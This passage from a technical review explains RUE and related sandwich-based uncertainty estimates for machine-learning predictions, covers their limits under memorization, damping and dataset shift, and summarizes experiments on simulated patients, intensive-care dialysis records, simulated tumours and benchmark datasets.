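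For large samples, RUE's parameter covariance is H⁻¹LLᵀH⁻¹, apart from damping. Statisticians call this the sandwich estimator because LLᵀ sits between two copies of H⁻¹. If the model describes the outcomes and their noise correctly, LLᵀ is close to H, and the sandwich reduces to the Laplace covariance. Even if the model is wrong, the sandwich estimates how much the parameters would vary between samples. Giordano, Jordan and Broderick show that the linear step with bootstrap weights is equivalent to standard large-sample approximations like this one. RUE's random draws therefore add little to the formula, except that running each θ* through the full model captures some of its nonlinearity.

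Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt (2025), in *General Uncertainty Estimation with Delta Variances*, write these estimates in one form, g(x)ᵀΣg(x), and work out what each choice of the matrix Σ measures. The sandwich matches the bootstrap and also the variation from leaving out one training case at a time. H⁻¹ matches the Laplace approximation. The inverse of LLᵀ measures how unusual a new case is compared with the training data. The leave-one-out result needs only a local minimum with an invertible Hessian and bounded second derivatives, which supports using the sandwich for neural networks. Their experiments, however, used a simplified version of the inverse of LLᵀ, partly because H is hard to invert safely.

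Their framework also covers quantities calculated from a prediction. In one example, they raise a one-year survival probability to the tenth power to estimate ten-year survival. If the one-year figure is 95% with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the ten-year figure is 60% with a standard deviation of about 6 points.

The sandwich uses training errors, which tend to be too small because the model was fitted to those same cases. Nodet and George (2026), in *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions*, replace each error with the error the model would make if that case had been left out. This left-out error can be computed without refitting the model, by dividing the training error by 1 − h_i, where h_i = g(x_i)ᵀH⁻¹g(x_i) measures how strongly the case influences the model's prediction for it. The formula is exact for a linear model and approximate for a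 neural network.

For the third case in the worked example, h is 9/14, so its error grows from −1 to −2.8. Fitting only the first two cases confirms this, giving a θ of 2.6 and a prediction of 7.8 at x = 3, where the true value is 5. The corrected standard deviation at x = 2 is 1.27, compared with 0.53 from RUE and 0.72 from exact bootstrap refits, so with three cases the correction overshoots the bootstrap. The correction matters most for models with many parameters per training case and has almost no effect when cases far outnumber parameters.

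Nodet and George also compare their corrected estimate with one that assumes the same noise level everywhere. If the corrected estimate is much higher, the likely cause is noisy outcomes nearby, and better measurements would help more than extra cases. They tested this on handwritten digits after scrambling some of the training labels. The ratio of the two estimates picked out test digits from the scrambled group with an AUC of 0.97.

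### Memory, computing time and the last layer

For a model with d parameters and n training cases, RUE must store a Hessian with d² entries and gradients with nd entries, and inverting the Hessian takes on the order of d³ operations. The Hessian has a million entries for a model with 1,000 parameters and a trillion for a model with a million parameters, which would take up about 4 terabytes at four bytes per entry. Schulam and Saria suggest, but do not test, approximating the Hessian or calculating its product with a vector without storing it, and keeping gradients for only some of the training cases.

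RUE is applied after training, but computing L requires the training cases. A hospital with only the finished model would therefore need the vendor to supply A, or the smaller covariance matrix if there are more training cases than parameters.

A common shortcut is to treat only the last layer of a neural network as uncertain. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, feeds 2,048 features into its last layer, so with a single output the Hessian has only about 4 million entries. Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026) study this shortcut in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* In their theory, which covers untrained networks, using all layers has an advantage only when training cases far outnumber the network's width, and in their experiments that advantage disappeared after training. With the language model GPT-2, the last layer was about as good as the full network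 at detecting errors, and the computation took 16 minutes instead of two and a half hours.

Wilson and colleagues studied Bayesian methods similar to Laplace, so their conclusion may not apply to RUE. Nodet and George tested a sandwich estimate on an image classifier and did find a loss. Its AUC for detecting misclassified images fell from 0.86 with all layers to 0.82 with the last layer alone. The AUC of the estimate that assumes one noise level fell much further, from 0.85 to 0.67. For a hospital with limited computing power, using only the last layer looks like a reasonable compromise if the estimate uses individual errors.

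### When a low score is misleading

Schulam and Saria do not derive the limits below, but most of them follow from their formulas.

A model that memorizes its training data has training errors near zero. Every term in Claim 1 contains a squared training error, so the score approaches zero for every patient, including patients unlike anyone in the data. Laplace does not have this problem because it does not use the errors. The leave-one-out correction can help, since a memorized case has h_i close to 1, and dividing by 1 − h_i enlarges its tiny error.

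Damping creates the problem seen in the new ward. If the data give a direction curvature c, and the errors have typical size r, that direction contributes to the variance in proportion to r²c/(c + λ)². This contribution peaks at r²/(4λ), when c equals λ, and then shrinks to zero as the amount of relevant data falls to zero. The density criterion therefore fails when there are no relevant data. Exact refits would not fix this if training penalizes large parameters, because every refit would set the new ward's parameter to zero, so the refits would agree despite having no evidence for the prediction. Nodet and George count this pull towards zero as bias, which an estimate of variance leaves out.

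Few real patients would score exactly zero, because their predictions also depend on parameters that the data do determine, but a second check is still sensible. *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles* (Madras, Atwood and D'Amour, 2019) measures how much of a new case's gradient lies in the low-curvature directions, along which many different models fit the training data equally well, and its score would flag the new ward.

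RUE also leaves out the randomness of training. *Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics* (2021), which presents RUE to physicists, assumes that models trained on different bootstrap samples end up with similar parameters. But neural networks start from random parameters and can end up with very different ones even when trained on the same data. In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates (2025) separated the two sources of variation in four image and text tasks. On average, resampling the data contributed only 0.21 to 0.55 times as much uncertainty as training randomness. They also tried a method much like RUE on one small network. Its estimates were about a tenth the size of those from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during prediction. The two sets of estimates were correlated, so a score like RUE's may still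 rank predictions usefully even when it is far too small.

Finally, RUE measures how much a prediction varies between samples from the same distribution, so it cannot flag the invented hospital's misleading 6.5% prediction for asthmatics. With 10,000 asthmatics in the records, that prediction would have a standard deviation of only 0.25 percentage points, although their risk without treatment is 13.5 points higher than the prediction.

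## Experiments: simulated patients, intensive-care records and benchmark data

Hospital records show how patients fared only under the treatment they received, so they cannot confirm a prediction about any other treatment. A simulation can generate the same patient's course with and without treatment, which allows both predictions to be checked. Schulam and Saria therefore measured the CGP's accuracy on simulated patients and used real intensive-care records mainly to illustrate what it can do.

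### Simulated patients

Each simulated patient spends 24 hours in hospital, where staff measure a severity marker at random times. High values mean good health. The marker follows one of three equally common courses: it declines, declines and then levels off, or stays stable. A treatment raises it by a fixed amount for two hours, and overlapping doses have no extra effect.

At each measurement, an action policy converts the marker's average over the previous two hours into a probability of treatment. Schulam and Saria generated training data under three policies:

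- Policy A treats sicker patients more. A patient whose marker averages −1 has a 62% chance of treatment, and one whose marker averages 1 has a 38% chance.
- Policy B treats healthier patients more, so the two percentages swap.
- Policy C multiplies policy A's probability by 0.2 for patients whose marker declines throughout, 0.9 for those who decline and level off, and 0.5 for stable patients. The records don't show which course a patient is on, so the course is an unmeasured confounder.

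Schulam and Saria compared the CGP with a baseline that was also a mixture of three Gaussian processes. At hour 12, the baseline predicts the marker's value at hour 24 under whatever treatment usually follows, and the CGP predicts it under no further treatment. Each model's risk score is the negative of its prediction, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They trained both models on data from each policy and tested them all on the same patients, who had been treated under policy A for the first 12 hours. A patient counted as at risk if the marker would end below zero without treatment.

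| Training policy | Model | Average change in risk score from A | Rank agreement with A | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Baseline | 0 | 1 | 0.853 |
| A | CGP | 0 | 1 | 0.872 |
| B | Baseline | 0.083 | 0.857 | 0.832 |
| B | CGP | 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.872 |
| C | Baseline | 0.162 | 0.640 | 0.806 |
| C | CGP | 0.128 | 0.562 | 0.829 |

Rank agreement is measured with Kendall's τ, the share of patient pairs that two models put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Switching the training data from policy A to policy B reversed about 7% of pairs for the baseline and 0.1% for the CGP. The baseline's AUC fell modestly, but a change of 0.083 in the score could matter a great deal to a hospital with a fixed cut-off. A patient in the same health might score 0.45 under one model and 0.53 under the other.

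Under policy C, which involved a hidden confounder, the CGP lost its advantage in stability. It reversed about 22% of pairs, compared with 18% for the baseline. Its AUC was still higher than the baseline's under the same policy, but lower than the 0.853 that the baseline achieved with data from policy A.

The first two policies gave the CGP close to ideal conditions. Its form matched the program that generated the patients, and both policies satisfied its assumptions by design. Treatment also depended only weakly on health, so both sick and healthy patients were often treated and often left untreated. Less overlap between the treated and untreated groups would have made the CGP's task harder. Schulam and Saria report that the baseline stayed unstable when they tried other policies, but they give no figures for those runs and no margins of error for the results in the table.

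A reviewer of the version that Schulam and Saria submitted objected that its experiments showed a better predictive model but didn't test predictions under different treatments. The reviewer suggested using the CGP to predict what would happen if a patient got drug A at hour 13, drug B at hour 13, or no drug, and expected it to do well if its assumptions held, "but you should evaluate this". The published simulation covers the no-drug case, since it compares predictions with untreated outcomes. But it has only one kind of treatment, so it cannot show whether the CGP would pick the better of two drugs or the right time for a dose.

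### Dialysis in intensive care

For the second experiment, Schulam and Saria took 428 patients with abnormal creatinine levels from MIMIC-II, a public database of intensive-care stays. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, and dialysis removes it. Each patient had 34 creatinine measurements on average, and the records included the times of three types of dialysis. Schulam and Saria trained the CGP on 300 patients, used 50 to choose the number of patient classes, and tested it on the other 78.

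The model they chose has three classes of patient, each with its own response to dialysis. The response is the sum of two curves, one that grows after the treatment and then fades, and one that settles at a lasting change. They compared this model with two simpler ones, one that ignores treatment and one with a single class of patient.

| Model | Mean absolute error, first 24 hours | Mean absolute error, 24–48 hours |
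|---|---|---|
| CGP | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| Three classes, no treatment effects | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| One class, with treatment effects | 0.43 | 0.65 |

The 95% confidence intervals for all four differences from the CGP exclude zero. Modelling treatment and allowing for different kinds of patient both improved the predictions.

These errors cover only predictions under the treatments that patients actually received, and the CGP had a built-in advantage over the model that ignores treatment. A doctor's decision to start dialysis tomorrow is evidence of how the patient will be doing then, and only a model that includes treatments can use it. Part of the 0.07 gain could therefore come from the doctors' judgement rather than from a correct estimate of what dialysis does.

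Schulam and Saria show counterfactual curves for four test patients. One had dialysis about once a day and improved steadily. The CGP predicts that this improvement would have ended if the dialysis had stopped early. Another had no treatment for the last 100 hours and did not improve. The CGP predicts that daily dialysis would have lowered this patient's creatinine. Schulam and Saria acknowledge that they could not evaluate these curves numerically without new experimental data from intensive care.

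The curve for the untreated patient might change a doctor's decision, but it is the harder one to trust, because the doctors may have withheld dialysis for a reason missing from the records. Dialysis is also a fairly easy case because it filters creatinine out of the blood, so nobody doubted the direction of its effect, only its size and duration.

### Choosing between treatments for simulated tumours

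*Continuous-Time Modeling of Counterfactual Outcomes Using Neural Controlled Differential Equations* (Seedat, Imrie and colleagues, 2022) came closer to the test that the reviewer wanted. Its model, TE-CDE, uses neural networks to describe how a patient's condition changes in continuous time. A second training objective pushes the model to summarize each patient's history without revealing which treatment the doctor chose.

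They simulated lung tumours in 10,000 training patients and another 10,000 test patients, with four options: chemotherapy, radiotherapy, both or neither. Patients with larger tumours were more likely to get treatment, and in most runs those at a later stage also had more frequent measurements. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error of the counterfactual predictions, as a percentage of the largest possible tumour volume, in the runs where measurement depended most on cancer stage:

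| Model | Treatment depends weakly on tumour size | Treatment depends strongly on tumour size |
|---|---|---|
| TE-CDE | 0.8% | 3.0% |
| TE-CDE without the second objective | 0.9% | 4.9% |
| Earlier neural network with fixed time steps | 1.3% | 4.8% |
| Gaussian process | 9.4% | 43.8% |

The Gaussian process in the last row was only "inspired by" the 2017 paper, so its poor result is weaker evidence against the CGP than it looks. Seedat and colleagues gave it the settings that Schulam and Saria had used for their simulated severity marker, which has little in common with a tumour. They also say it does not adjust for confounding that changes over time, which the CGP is meant to handle by conditioning on the recorded history. The result does lend some support to their complaint that Gaussian process models need a designer who already knows roughly how the disease and the treatment behave.

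Seedat and colleagues then had each model pick the treatment that would leave the smallest tumour five observations later. TE-CDE chose correctly more often than the two neural networks they compared it with. Its lead grew from about 4 percentage points to about 10 as treatment depended more strongly on tumour size, although every model became less accurate. The simulation again satisfied the main assumption, because the records included the tumour sizes that determined who got treated.

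Seedat and colleagues also tested TE-CDE and the earlier network on real intensive-care records, predicting white blood cell counts after antibiotics. The two models were almost equally accurate for the treatments that patients had received, although the earlier network's errors had been about 60% larger in the most confounded simulation. The researchers warn against using such records to compare counterfactual models, for the same reason that limits the dialysis experiment.

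Neither study used data from a randomized trial. Researchers could train a model on ordinary records and then compare its predictions for each treatment with the results from the trial group that received that treatment. This would test the assumption that there are no hidden confounders. In a simulation, researchers choose whether that assumption holds.

Seedat and colleagues also tried withholding uncertain predictions, using dropout to measure uncertainty. They found that fewer than 10% of the predictions caused most of the total error, and that withholding the most uncertain ones lowered the error on the rest. Unlike RUE, dropout has to be part of the network during training.

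### Finding errors in benchmark data

Schulam and Saria tested RUE on eight public, non-medical datasets that researchers often use to compare uncertainty methods. The task in each is to predict a number, such as a Boston house price, the strength of concrete or the quality of a red wine.

They randomly split each dataset into training and test cases twenty times. They trained on 90% of the cases in the four smaller datasets, but on only about 600 in each of the four larger ones, because uncertainty scores are most useful when data are scarce. Every model was a neural network with one hidden layer of 50 units and the same training settings. With eight input features, such a network has 501 parameters, nearly as many as the training cases, so this is a demanding test of a method whose theory assumes large samples.

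RUE had three rivals, all of which also work on a finished model:

- The Laplace approximation uses the curvature of the training error but ignores the size of the errors.
- A density estimate trusts a prediction more if many training cases have similar raw features.
- "Bootstrap SGD" resamples the training cases as RUE does, but takes one small step along the gradient and ignores curvature.

The task was to detect wrong predictions. Schulam and Saria counted a prediction as wrong if its error exceeded a chosen tolerance. They calculated each score's AUC for tolerances ranging from very strict to very lenient.

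RUE had the highest AUC on most datasets at most tolerances. On the energy-efficiency data, it separated right from wrong predictions well at every tolerance. But on data from a power plant, every method's AUC stayed below 0.56, barely better than guessing. Schulam and Saria don't explain the failure. Most errors there may have come from noise in the outcome that was similar for all cases, which no score of this kind can predict. Before relying on the score, a hospital could run the same test on its own held-back patients to check how well it works for them.

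In the second test, Schulam and Saria examined whether the scores could produce good probability forecasts. They turned each prediction into a bell curve whose variance was the squared score plus a constant for noise. They estimated the constant from the training errors. They judged the forecasts by negative log likelihood, which is low when the curve gives high probability to the true value. They compared the results with those of methods that estimate uncertainty during training, including deep ensembles, which combine several networks trained from different random starts.

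| Dataset | RUE | Bootstrap SGD | Laplace | Deep ensembles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 2.54 | 2.55 | 4.12 | 2.39 |
| Power plant | 2.88 | 2.90 | 4.51 | 2.78 |
| Energy efficiency | 2.27 | 2.32 | 3.66 | 1.40 |
| Yachts | 3.02 | 2.99 | 3.88 | 1.18 |

Schulam and Saria call RUE competitive with the specialized methods, which is fair for housing and the power plant. But on the yacht data, the gap of 1.84 means that deep ensembles typically gave the true value about six times as much probability density. RUE was also barely better than Bootstrap SGD on most datasets, perhaps because both methods' results depended mostly on the noise constant they share. Laplace may have done poorly partly because an adjustment for the noise level was missing. That adjustment would hardly affect the first test, though, because multiplying every score by the same number doesn't change their order.

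Schulam and Saria took the figures for deep ensembles from the paper that introduced the method, and they do not say how many training cases that paper used. If it used more than 600 on the larger datasets, such as the power plant data, the comparison on those datasets is unfair to RUE. A difference in training cases cannot explain the gap on the yacht data, which they did not cut down. They suspect that tuning the training settings for each dataset would have improved RUE's results.

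Random splits also made the test cases similar to the training cases, so the experiments did not test RUE under dataset shift, when a hospital would most need a warning.

### Later tests on patients, missing groups and unfamiliar inputs

Nicora, Rios and colleagues (2022) introduced medical data to this line of work in *Evaluating pointwise reliability of machine learning prediction*. They applied the density and local fit criteria from Saria and Subbaswamy's tutorial to simulated data and to predictions of death in intensive care. They argue that a classifier's own probability cannot replace these criteria. A model may give a patient a 0.89 probability of having a tumour, but that figure can be misleading if the training data barely cover the patient's group. The study applies the principles behind RUE to patient data, but it does not test whether warnings improve care.

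*Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics* applied RUE beyond its original benchmarks, to a network with about a thousand parameters that recognizes two phases of a chain of interacting quantum particles. The physicists also added scrambled inputs to the test set. The network was confident about some of them, so those could not have been detected from its confidence alone. Local ensembles, the extrapolation check by Madras and colleagues, gave every scrambled input a raised score, which supports using the check alongside RUE.

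Nodet and George also removed one digit from the training set in their experiment with scrambled digit labels, where the task was to sort digits into two arbitrary categories. Their corrected version of RUE's formula picked out test images of the scrambled digit with an AUC of 0.92 and images of the missing digit with an AUC of 0.79. With images of clothing, the figures were 0.80 and 0.68, and they varied widely between runs. The lower AUCs for missing classes fit the weakness of RUE's formula where relevant data are absent.

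The scores also indicated where better data would help. After Nodet and George corrected the scrambled labels and continued training, the original scores predicted with an AUC of 0.89 which misclassified digits would become correctly classified. When they supplied the missing digit instead, the AUC was 0.81.

In a standard image-recognition task, they compared the same score with an ensemble of ten networks. The ensemble was better at detecting misclassified images, with an AUC of 0.88 against 0.86 for one type of network and 0.80 against 0.75 for another, but it took hours to compute, while the score took minutes. For a hospital that cannot retrain its model, an AUC 0.02 to 0.05 lower seems acceptable.

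Ribbon, RUE's close relative, has had a more direct test outside the training range. Gibson and colleagues trained small networks on noisy points from a sine curve between −π and π, then tested them both there and between 4 and 6. Each method drew a band that should contain the true curve at 90% of points. The table shows how often it did, averaged over ten trials:

| Method | Inside training range | Outside training range | Time after training |
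|---|---|---|---|
| Ribbon | 90.2% | 86.1% | 0.03 seconds |
| Laplace | 75.3% | 74.5% | 0.01 seconds |
| Bootstrap with full refits | 74.1% | 60.5% | 4.1 seconds |
| Dropout | 87.5% | 0% | 0.4 seconds |
| Deep ensemble | 17.7% | 37.3% | 2.1 seconds |

Surprisingly, Ribbon beat full refits, even though it uses a shortcut to approximate a form of bootstrap. This is probably because Gibson and colleagues adjusted the width of Ribbon's bands to give the right coverage on validation data. RUE has no such adjustment, so these figures probably overstate its performance. The networks also had only ten hidden units, and Gibson and colleagues caution against reading the ensemble's result as a general failure of ensembles.

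Ribbon's advantage shrank on real data. For California house prices, its 90% intervals contained the true value for 91.8% of ordinary districts and 89.6% of the most unusual ones, but deep ensembles did equally well, with 91.7% and 90.0%. The unusual districts came from the same dataset as the rest, so this was a much milder shift than a move to another hospital. On handwritten digits, Ribbon and Laplace performed almost identically, and the deep ensemble was more accurate and gave better probability forecasts than either.
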